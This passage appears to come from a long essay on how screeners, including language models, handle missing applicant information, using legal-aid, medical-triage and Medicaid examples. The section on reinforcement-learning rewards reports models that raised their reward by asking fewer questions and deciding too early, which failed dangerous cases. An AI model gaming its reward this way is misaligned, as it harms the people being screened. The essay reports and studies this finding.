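Suppose the office has a second question that is as good as the one about court papers, and that the two answers are independent given whether the tenant qualifies. A tenant who answers "no" to the first question has a 7% chance of qualifying. If they answer "yes" to the second, the chance returns to 40% and the office hands the case over. If they answer "no" again, it falls to 0.8% and the office denies them. Asking the second question reduces the cost for these tenants from 1 to 0.39, and the cost of the whole plan from 0.92 to 0.57.

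If each question added 0.2 to the total instead of 0.1, a program that looked only one step ahead would not ask any, because one question would bring the total to 1.02. Asking the follow-up as well would lower it to 0.73. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short-sightedness as a limitation of their method. A program can look further ahead when it has a short list of fixed questions, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly.

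*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed a general method for repeated observations. After each answer, the user updates a ratio comparing how likely the answers so far would be under each of two hypotheses. Here, each "yes" multiplies the ratio in favour of qualifying by nine and each "no" divides it by nine. The user stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit, and otherwise asks again. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. So a screener that always asks ten questions asks more than it needs to when a tenant's first two or three answers are enough.

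The calculation above assumes the answers are independent, but tenants' answers often aren't. A tenant who throws away unopened letters will say there are no court papers and no hearing date. If the second answer adds no information, the chance is still 7% after both, but an office that counts them as separate evidence puts it at 0.8% and denies the tenant. The office should therefore prefer a follow-up question that could reveal a mistake in the first answer, such as whether anyone has left papers at the door.

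### Facts the tenant cannot know, and answers the tenant can guess

A tenant may not yet know that their landlord has sued, so asking "Has your landlord filed a case?" could get an honest but wrong "no". The office should check the court's register instead, if it can.

A search can fail as well. In Wang and colleagues' model, a record contains the missing fact with probability $r$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

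$$\frac{r\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-r+r\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If $r$ is 60% and $\alpha$ is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point, another search is no longer likely to be worthwhile, and the agent should ask a person. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits.

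When only the tenant can help, the office should ask about things the tenant has seen. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a program that does this for faulty machines. If a water pump sometimes fails to start, the program might ask whether the motor hums or stays silent, which the owner may well have noticed. It treats the owner's theory about the cause as one possibility to test, not as evidence. A legal aid office could likewise ask who sent a letter and what its heading says, and leave someone else to decide whether the letter is a court summons.

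Marozzo and Liò's program leaves its estimates unchanged when the user answers "I don't know". In the tenant's case, this is right only if qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to give that answer. Leaving the estimates unchanged when someone doesn't reply requires the same assumption. If the office passes everyone who doesn't know to a person, the question about court papers is worth asking only when at least 56% of tenants can answer it.

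Some questions reveal which answer the office wants. If the message reads "We can only help tenants who have court papers. Have you received any?", more unqualified tenants will say yes, either because they are lying or because they hope a letter from the landlord counts. If the share of unqualified tenants who say yes rises from 10% to a little over 14%, the question no longer helps enough to justify asking it. At 20%, a tenant who says yes has a 75% chance of qualifying. Accepting that tenant is then no better than a review, so asking doesn't improve the decision at all.

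Hiding the rule can also lead tenants to leave out facts that would help them. The office can reduce this problem by naming the topic without revealing the passing answer: "What papers have you received about your home, who sent them, and what dates are on them?" It could also ask for a photo, which is harder to get wrong or make up. But a photo takes more effort to send, and if the office denies people who don't reply, losing even one or two more tenants in a hundred would do more harm than the better evidence is likely to prevent.

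## What happens when language models ask

The calculations about court papers assume that the screener asks a useful question and draws the right conclusion from the reply. Language models were bad at this in 2024. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into interviews. One program played the patient and held the full record. A language model played the doctor, starting with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. At each turn, it could ask the patient a question or choose an answer to the exam question.

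Letting the models ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, in relative terms, compared with giving them the same few facts and no chance to ask. GPT-4 was an exception. In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that weren't in the record.

Li and colleagues then took GPT-3.5's conversations, removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. Working from that paragraph, the model was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than when it asked no questions. So its questions had collected useful facts, but it used them badly when they came as a dialogue.

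Checking confidence before each turn helped more. The model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, writing down its reasons each time, and averaged the ratings. It asked another question unless the average was high enough. Accuracy was 12.1% higher in relative terms than without questions, which closed about half of the accuracy gap between starting with a few facts and having the whole record.

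Researchers have since worked on separate parts of the problem. Marozzo and Liò describe programs that choose medical questions by information gain. They also describe EviMed, a 2026 test in which models that reasoned well did not necessarily collect evidence well. Some newer models ask readily when they have the option, but knowing when to ask and using the answer well remain difficult.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

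Yang and Wu, who argued for separating "ask" from "defer", tested the idea on 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions. Each patient appeared four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. The model could diagnose, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician, and the prompt did not indicate how much evidence was hidden. If the model asked, it picked one item from a list of the hidden facts and received the answer from the record. It then had to diagnose or defer.

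Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were given the same 200 situations. In 137 of them, at least two of the models chose different actions. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of situations when it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. Qwen asked the most. It asked for more information in 80% of situations when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% even when it had all the evidence. Some of the disagreement may come from settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off and the other two ran on default settings. Even so, an office's choice of model could determine whether an applicant gets a decision, a question or a deferral.

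Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen chose its questions well by replacing each fact it had asked for with one drawn at random from the same list. They did this for the 105 situations where Qwen asked and there was something to learn.

| After the answer | Qwen chose the question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen gives a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen gives a correct diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Share of its diagnoses that are correct | 65% | 67% |

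The difference in the first row is borderline statistically significant, and the difference in the second could easily be chance. The chosen fact differed from the random one in 81 of the situations. It led to a better outcome in 16 of these, a worse one in 16 and an equally good one in 49. Getting an answer to its own question seems to have made Qwen more likely to decide, but did not clearly make it more accurate.

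Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, diagnosing or abstaining. The totals below follow from the differences they report.

| Outcome in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Yang and Wu count 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses as rescued, meaning that Qwen either corrected them or deferred. The totals imply that only one of the 14 became a correct diagnosis and the other 13 went to a clinician. However, 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses were lost, and Qwen gave a wrong diagnosis in at least 12 situations that had not produced one before.

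Qwen did slightly worse when evidence was incomplete, which is when asking should help most. Its wrong diagnoses fell by two overall and by seven in the situations with full evidence, so they must have risen by five in the 150 situations with incomplete evidence. The drop with full evidence probably occurred because half of those situations ended in a question that nobody could answer.

An extra option helps a model only if the model uses it in the right cases. Qwen asked when there was nothing to learn and often diagnosed wrongly after getting an answer, so the proof that a free answer can't make the expected result worse doesn't apply to it.

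The three options led to two fewer errors but 29 more undecided cases. Under the legal aid office's illustrative costs, reviewing those 29 cases costs 29, while two wrongful denials cost 40 and two wrongful acceptances cost 8. The trade would therefore be worthwhile only if both avoided errors were wrongful denials. These figures leave out the cost of asking.

The experiment let Qwen ask only one question, so it then had to diagnose or defer even when a second answer would have settled the case. The experiment also didn't establish which action was right in each situation, so some of the 43 lost diagnoses may have been lucky guesses that a careful doctor would also have withheld.

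### Asking well and judging well

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested the two skills separately, using records of 4,041 real emergency department visits. One language model played the triage nurse and could see the patient's vital signs, demographics and some earlier records. A second model played the patient and had facts that a patient could report, such as symptoms, pain and medications. A program checked that each fact the simulated patient disclosed was in the record.

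The 11 models in the study began in much the same way, asking mostly about the main complaint, the details of the symptoms, and pain. After six rounds, every model had obtained about 53% of the facts that the patient could report. They diverged once they had used up the obvious questions, and by the tenth round they had obtained between 58% and 68%. Several of the models that learned the most used more open-ended follow-ups, although the study can't show that these were the cause. An open question can bring out something the screener didn't think to ask about, such as the children in the tenant's household.

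In a second experiment, every model read the same finished conversations and rated how urgent each patient's case was from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the models. The agreement score is 1 if the ratings always match those that hospital staff recorded and 0 if they match no better than chance. Large misses lower the score more than small ones.

| Model | Facts obtained in ten rounds | Agreement on urgency |
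|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68% | 0.05 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 68% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 66% | 0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 58% | 0.40 |

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts of the 11 models but agreed least with the recorded urgency, while Gemma-4-12B tied for the fewest facts and was among the better models at judging urgency. An office that picks a model because it is good at gathering facts may therefore get one that judges urgency poorly, and might do better to use one model to ask questions and another to decide. The recorded urgency is a human judgment and can be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain such large differences between models reading the same conversations.

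*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how models use answers as they arrive. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read increasingly long portions of triage conversations, starting with only the patient's main complaint. They rated urgency after each portion, and their ratings generally did not improve as they read more. Switching on the models' reasoning did not fix this.

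The researchers then edited the conversations. Deleting later exchanges barely changed the models' accuracy, but deleting the exchanges about the main complaint changed it at every later point. When they moved those exchanges to the end, accuracy returned to its usual level as soon as the model reached them. So the models seem to rely on the complaint for its content, not only because it comes first.

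When asked, Claude and GPT could list warning signs from the later parts of the conversation, and they found more of them in the most urgent cases, so they hadn't overlooked the later answers. But the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read assigned less probability to the true urgency level as the conversation continued. In a typical case, that probability fell to about half its starting value in the least affected model and to about a sixth in the most affected.

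In 50 of the conversations, models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. Most models committed within the first half of the conversation after the main complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' agreement scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, and the best model scored 0.30.

The later answers did contain useful information. Zhu and colleagues gave a simple statistical program the facts from each conversation as a structured list. Its ratings improved as the list grew, and after ten rounds it matched the recorded urgency 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested also did much better with the complete written record, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70. These results, along with GPT-3.5's improvement when it read a paragraph, suggest that a screener should copy the answers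 into a form and decide from the form. But hospital staff wrote those records, and a form that a model fills in might leave out more.

In the tenant's case, the main complaint is that the landlord wants them out by Friday. A model that focuses on that deadline could ask about court papers, get a clear answer and still give the same rating as before. An office can easily test for this by running the same message with opposite answers and checking whether the rating changes.

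### When people supply the facts

All these experiments used invented or simulated patients, who reply to every question and don't get confused. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 adults in the UK take the patient's role in written medical scenarios and say which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

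The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario directly, but participants using them named one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with chatbots. Participants with chatbots chose the right kind of care in at most 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group, while the chatbots alone averaged 56.3%.

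The loss happened in two stages. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, so they either didn't get some of the information they needed or misread it. Then many participants left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them right, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

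Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. The chatbots made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

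A screener that makes the decision itself avoids the second loss, because the applicant doesn't have to pick out the right suggestion. The first loss remains, because the chatbots in this study left participants to decide what to mention, and a tenant who doesn't know that household size matters won't mention it unless asked. The models date from 2024, and participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or people with real illnesses.

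The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also struggled with different scenarios than people did, so a developer who tests a screener only on simulated tenants could fix the wrong problems.

### Training models to ask

Developers usually train models to interview by letting them practise on simulated patients and rewarding good results, but choosing the reward is the difficult part. *ResidencyRL* (2026) lists several systems trained this way, including Doctor-R1 and Baichuan-M2 from 2025.

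*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) shows the problem with the obvious way to reward a model, which is to score its final decision and subtract a small penalty for each question. If a decision earns 0.90 and the model asked three questions at 0.03 each, the reward is 0.81. This single reward, given at the end of the conversation, doesn't indicate which questions helped, while skipping a question reliably avoids a 0.03 penalty. Models trained this way often raised their average reward but committed to a decision too early, sometimes after one question, and failed on rare, dangerous cases.

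Murphy and Saenz therefore added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty:

$$R = U - c\,n + \lambda \sum_t \Phi_t.$$

Here $U$ is the score for the final decision, $c$ is the penalty for each question, $n$ is the number of questions, $\Phi_t$ is the fall in entropy after answer $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that fall. In one simulated patient with dangerous abdominal pain, the best possible program asked for four findings before choosing emergency treatment. The model trained only on outcomes asked for one and stopped too soon, while the one trained with the extra credit asked for four and chose correctly.

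Across three training runs on diagnostic cases, the extra credit improved results on new cases. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so there is little evidence about dangerous cases. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning for each task, since the model asks too few questions if the credit is too small and too many if it is too large. In another experiment, further training of a model that already asked carefully raised its average reward by reducing the number of questions it asked, but its results on high-risk cases got worse.

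This credit would also favour the question about court papers over the one about income, because the court papers question reduces uncertainty more. But the income question is worth more to a legal aid office. A developer could avoid this problem by giving credit for reducing expected loss instead.

Other projects grade the questions themselves. *Dr. Assistant* (2026) first trains a model on examples of diagnostic reasoning, then rewards it during practice interviews, based partly on another language model's scores. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to prefer questions that are clear, answerable and relevant to the diagnosis. Its interview test changes only the part that writes questions, not the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions.

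Some problems can be addressed with instructions in the prompt. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) prompts the model to treat "I don't know" as unknown rather than as a no, to avoid asking about that topic again, and to group two to four closely related items into one question. A legal aid office could copy these instructions without training a model, though prompting doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

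The largest gains come with very long interviews. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini model trained on simulated psychiatric patients and rewarded for diagnosis, communication and safety. To test it, 32 psychiatrists played patients who held back crucial facts until the model had earned their trust and asked about the right subject. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model they were reading, rated the trained model higher than the original in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

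Training also reduced undertriage from 30.5% to 12.9% on simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Yet in a separate set of simulated interviews, the trained model still missed at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. In the interviews with psychiatrists, it took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model.

A tenant with a Friday deadline might not sit through 60 turns, even though psychiatrists playing a role will. If 1% of tenants gave up after each message, about 8% would be gone after 8 messages and about 45% after 60. An office that denies people who stop replying would wrongly deny many more tenants than better questions could save. A reward for a legal aid screener should therefore count people who drop out, and the simulated tenants should sometimes stop answering.

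### Interviews with real patients

The largest trial with people describing their own symptoms supports letting the model lead the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Each of the four was more accurate than the user-guided version, with a reported average improvement of 27.57%.

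Two of the interviewing versions used standard questions from medical training, and the other two chose their own. The right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. A fixed list is useful for an office with limited resources because staff can check it in advance and everyone gets the same chance to mention the facts that matter.

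These accuracy figures come from a clinician review of only 517 participants, about 4% of the total, drawn from the 1,228 who reported a clinician's diagnosis. People who saw a clinician and then answered a follow-up survey may differ from the rest, although the researchers found only small differences in age, gender and type of illness. The trial also measured whether the chatbot named the right illness, which is easier to check than whether it would have turned away someone who needed help.

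In a smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview 100 patients in Boston in the days before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

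The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the interviews improved anyone's care. Its patients were also easier to interview than many people who seek help. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues also required patients to have English as a primary language and a device other than a mobile phone, which would have excluded a tenant typing on a phone in a second language.

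## Rejecting by default

Some applicants never supply the missing information, however well the screener asks, so the office needs a rule for them. The simplest rule is to reject their applications by default, usually after a deadline for supplying the missing item. This rule takes little work to run, and applicants can know in advance exactly what will happen.

Defenders of the rule claim that applicants hold the missing facts, that a firm deadline makes people supply them, that staff have no time to chase them, that a lenient office attracts fraud, and that the effort of applying separates people who need help from people who don't. Each claim is partly true but faces a serious objection.

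### Who holds the missing facts

A tenant knows their own income and who lives in their home, and can usually prove both more easily than a legal aid office could find out. This is the usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the applicant, so that the applicant loses if the evidence leaves the question open. Without that burden, people could gain by leaving out whatever would disqualify them.

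But a burden of proof also needs a standard. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the tenant with a 40% chance of qualifying would fail that test. A 50% standard suits disputes in which both errors are equally bad. Under the illustrative weights for the two errors, an office without reviewers should accept anyone with more than about a 17% chance of qualifying, so it could put the burden on this tenant and still accept them.

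In public programs, the agency often already has the facts. States must try to renew Medicaid coverage from data they hold before they ask enrollees for anything. GAO's *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that over 60% of renewals after the pandemic pause needed nothing from the enrollee. The share ranged from 7% in one state to almost 100% in another. Enrollees probably don't differ that much between states, so many facts were "missing" only because the state hadn't looked them up.

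Some boxes on a form are blank because the question doesn't apply. From late 2019, US Citizenship and Immigration Services returned certain humanitarian applications, including asylum claims, if the applicant had left any box empty, even the middle name of someone who has none. The agency had a reason to dislike blanks, since an empty box can mean either "none" or "skipped". But a returned form didn't count as filed, and asylum seekers generally have to apply within a year of arriving. Applicants sued in November 2020, in *Vangala v. USCIS*, and the agency dropped the practice the next month. A 2021 settlement let people whose forms the agency had returned keep their original filing dates.

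### Whether a deadline makes people reply

People put off tedious tasks until something depends on them, so a firm rule may well produce more complete files than a polite request. Suppose the legal aid office has 1,000 incomplete files, 400 of them from tenants who qualify. Reviewing every file costs 1,000. A strict office instead decides the files that tenants complete and denies the rest. If a share $c$ of the qualified tenants complete their files, the strict rule costs

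$$20 \times 400 \times (1-c) = 8{,}000\,(1-c).$$

This is less than 1,000 only if $c$ is above 87.5%. The strict rule is more expensive if the office loses more than 50 of the 400 qualified tenants.

Most of the assumptions behind this figure favor the strict rule. The calculation assumes that a completed file settles the case correctly, that completing it is no burden to the tenant, and that requests are free. If each request costs 0.1, the threshold rises to 88.75%. The calculation also assumes that no tenant would complete a file without the threat of denial. If half of all tenants would answer a friendly request, a lenient office has only 500 files left to review, and the strict rule needs replies from more than 93.75% of the qualified tenants to beat it.

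Assuming that its reviewers never make mistakes favors the lenient office. If they make each kind of error 10% of the time, reviewing all 1,000 files costs 2,040, and the strict rule matches that if only 74.5% of the qualified tenants reply.

The Medicaid eligibility reviews after the pandemic pause tested how people respond to such deadlines on a very large scale. According to GAO, states had completed 89.0 million reviews by September 2024 and removed almost 19 million people for procedural reasons. The risk of losing health insurance is a stronger incentive to respond than most offices can offer.

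*Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* points out that the states never decided whether these people still qualified, so nobody knows how many did. GAO reports that about 14% of the people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were back on the program by March 2024. That figure is a poor measure of wrongful removals, because some who returned had become eligible again in the meantime, and some who had qualified throughout never came back.

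Better evidence comes from people who have both Medicaid and Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, because they often live on fixed incomes that are unlikely to rise enough to disqualify them. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped*, nearly one in seven low-income Medicare beneficiaries lost Medicaid for at least a month, and fewer than a third of those re-enrolled within six months. If most of them still qualified, as seems likely, neither the threat of losing coverage nor the loss itself led most of them to complete the paperwork.

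*Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding* describes a survey of low-income households in four southern states in late 2023. Nearly half of the adults who had left Medicaid were uninsured, and those who had left reported more disruption to their medical care than those who had stayed. The survey can't show how many of the people who left still qualified.

### Proof of work in Nebraska

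A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to prove that they work, study or do another qualifying activity. Nebraska started enforcing this requirement eight months before the federal deadline. The state can confirm some people's work from its own data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) cites the state's estimate that up to 28,000 others might have to take action, and adds that they would have to do so twice a year.

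*It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) gives the early results in its headline, based on data from the first months. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that in September 2025 the state already matched or beat the national average on several measures of renewal, and that 88% of the people who kept their coverage did so without sending in anything. Even then, 53% of its removals were procedural.

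Supporters expect the work requirement to push people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Connecticut Public's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (2026). Opponents cite research in which earlier work requirements did not raise employment and many people lost coverage because they didn't know the rules or couldn't manage the paperwork. Forecasts of national coverage losses by 2028 range from 3 million to 8.6 million people. The Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more uninsured people by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The amount saved can't settle the dispute, because removing a working person who missed a form saves as much as removing someone who doesn't meet the requirement.

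### Scarce staff and the fear of fraud

If nobody has time to review incomplete files, the office needs a default, but the lack of time alone doesn't make denial the right one. For the tenant at 40%, accepting without a review has an expected loss of 2.4, and denying has an expected loss of 8. Denial has the lower expected loss only if the loss from a wrongful acceptance is more than about 13, instead of the 4 assumed so far. It could be that high in an office whose lawyers are all busy.

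Denials also create work because people reapply. *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* found that new Medicaid applications rose sharply once removals resumed, and rose more in states that made a larger share of decisions on procedural grounds. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* puts the cost to Medicaid at up to $500 each time someone loses and regains coverage.

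AI might weaken the argument from scarcity by making it easier to ask for missing facts. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. They trained a small language model to draft follow-up questions for workers who had quit their jobs and for their employers. Eight of the agency's adjudicators then wrote questions for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the model and weeks without it. Other staff compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

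The adjudicators liked the tool, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. The comparisons showed no clear improvement in quality either. The model did better against the questions staff had sent when the claims were new. Reviewers preferred its unedited draft in 54% of these comparisons and the original in 31%, though there were only 90. Magesh and colleagues suggest that adjudicators in the trial may have taken more care than staff facing a backlog. A model could therefore help most in overloaded offices, where default rejection is most tempting, though the trial doesn't show this directly. It also couldn't show whether claimants would have answered the questions, since nobody sent them.

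Fraud is also a reasonable worry, because people who don't qualify may start applying if an office becomes known for overlooking gaps. Suppose 80% of the 400 qualified tenants reply under the strict rule, so its total loss is 1,600. Reviewing everyone has a loss of 1,000, plus 1 for each extra applicant the lenient policy attracts. The strict rule then has the lower loss only if leniency attracts more than 600 extra applicants, a rise of 60%.

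People who commit fraud also have good reason to submit a complete file, forging documents if necessary. Missing information is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and an agency that treats it as strong evidence can accuse innocent people, as happened in Michigan. Magesh and colleagues recount that a system the state introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

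Claimants who sued over Michigan's system said that unanswered questionnaires were part of the problem. According to a federal appeals court's summary of their account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), when the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud automatically. This is much harsher than rejecting by default, because an ordinary denial for missing proof leaves open whether the person qualified, whereas Michigan's system treated silence as proof that the person had lied.

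### Effort as a way to sort applicants

One defence of paperwork is that the burden itself is useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use "ordeal" for a burden that applicants must bear and that benefits nobody directly. In their example, one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces an applicant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person and leaves the first 89 units better off. The government therefore learns who needs the benefit more without measuring need.

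A restriction can even help the people it burdens. In another of their examples, a government wants to support a low earner without tempting a high earner to work less and claim the same payment. If the low earner may work as much as they like, the government can pay at most 1.25 without tempting the high earner. If it caps claimants' earnings below what the low earner would choose to earn, claiming becomes less attractive to the high earner, and the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner is then better off overall.

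However, both people in the first example are eligible, so under the definitions used for screening, losing the one who gives up is a wrongful denial. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept it because that person would have gained little. Their argument also requires the ordeal to be much harder for impostors than for the intended recipients, but paperwork can easily be harder for the intended recipients. If a form takes a tenant with poor English 110 units of effort and a well-organised tenant 5, it screens out the first, who would gain 100, and keeps the second, who would gain 10. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that any workable set of restrictions will deny some intended recipients and let some impostors through.

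Kleven and Kopczuk's *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (2008; final version 2011) counts eligible people who never apply as a kind of false rejection. In its model, each extra piece of evidence a government demands, such as a document, interview or medical opinion, makes its assessment of applicants more accurate but also makes applying harder.

Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to an eligible person, who has a 60% chance of approval, and the effort of applying is equivalent to 50. Applying is worthwhile because the expected benefit is 60. The agency then asks for more proof, which raises the chance of approval to 80% and the effort to 90. The agency's decisions are now more accurate, but this person no longer applies because the effort exceeds the expected benefit of 80. An agency that checks only the applications it receives would see the improvement in accuracy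 but not the loss of this applicant.

In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, when the budget can't cover everyone, the best program is always complex, because complexity keeps out people who don't qualify. That program also always loses some eligible people. Their argument therefore means that an office has to count the applicants it loses before it can say that a demanding form works.

Deshpande and Li (2019) counted them for US disability benefits in *Who Is Screened Out?*, a study of 118 closings of local Social Security Administration offices. These offices help people apply but don't decide whether they are disabled, so closing one makes applying harder without changing the medical standard. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

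Applications fell by 10% after a closing, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If the closings had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. Each zip code lost about 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per quarter. If all the lost approvals came from people who gave up applying, nearly four in five of those people would have been approved, compared with about half of applicants before. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

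Crowding at neighboring offices explained 54% of the fall in applications, while longer journeys explained only 4%. Using the government's own standard of who deserves benefits, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. But if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closings did more good than harm.

Hassles have improved targeting elsewhere. Deshpande and Li describe an experiment by Alatas and colleagues in Indonesia, where making households apply in person for a welfare program, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly screened out those with higher incomes. In a US experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, people who enrolled in food aid after getting help with the application were healthier on average and received smaller benefits than other enrollees. This suggests that the hassle had kept out less needy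 people.

The kind of effort required may explain part of the difference. Waiting in line costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings than a poorly paid one, but a complicated form is hardest for people who read poorly or are ill. Default rejection mostly requires effort of the kind that forms do. A tenant a few days from eviction may badly need a lawyer but also has little time for forms.

### How much process a denial needs

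In the United States, the Constitution limits how a government may deny benefits, because it can't take away something people are entitled to without due process of law. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when the state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. He answered that his condition had not improved. The agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and invited him to respond in writing before the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first. To decide how much process someone is due, the Court weighs three things:

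- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to reach a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, that the decision rested mainly on medical reports, so a hearing would add little, and that he would receive full back pay if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

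The error rate was hard to establish even in the Supreme Court, because it depended on which cases one counted. Later decisions had reversed 3.3% of all the agency's findings, but 58.6% of those that people had appealed.

The test resembles the calculations for the tenant, though courts don't put numbers on it. A safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the burden it creates. If a reminder creates a burden of 0.1 and a wrongful denial does harm of 20, reminders are worthwhile when more than one in 200 prevents a wrongful denial.

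Default rejection looks harder to justify under this test than the decision in Eldridge's case. The agency in that case had medical evidence, whereas an agency that denies a case for a missing form may have no evidence about whether the person qualifies. The risk of error is therefore probably higher, and a phone call could reduce it a lot. Back pay also can't make up for a tenant having already lost their home. But someone who received a clear notice and ignored it has had a chance to be heard, and the Constitution doesn't generally guarantee a second one.

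The test applies to governments, so it doesn't normally cover a private legal aid office. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people who already receive it, although many lower courts protect applicants.

### Milder forms of the rule

An office can set deadlines without permanently rejecting tenants who miss the first one. The table compares several policies for the same 1,000 files. It assumes that 80% of tenants, qualified or not, complete their files after one request, and that half of the rest do so after a reminder. It also assumes that each request or reminder counts as a loss of 0.1 and that reviewers make no mistakes.

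| Policy | Qualified tenants who get no help | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review every file without asking | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask once, then deny | 80 | 1,700 |
| Ask, remind, then deny | 40 | 920 |
| Ask, remind, deny, but reopen the case if the proof arrives late | 20 | 620 |
| Ask, remind, then have a person review the rest | 0 | 220 |

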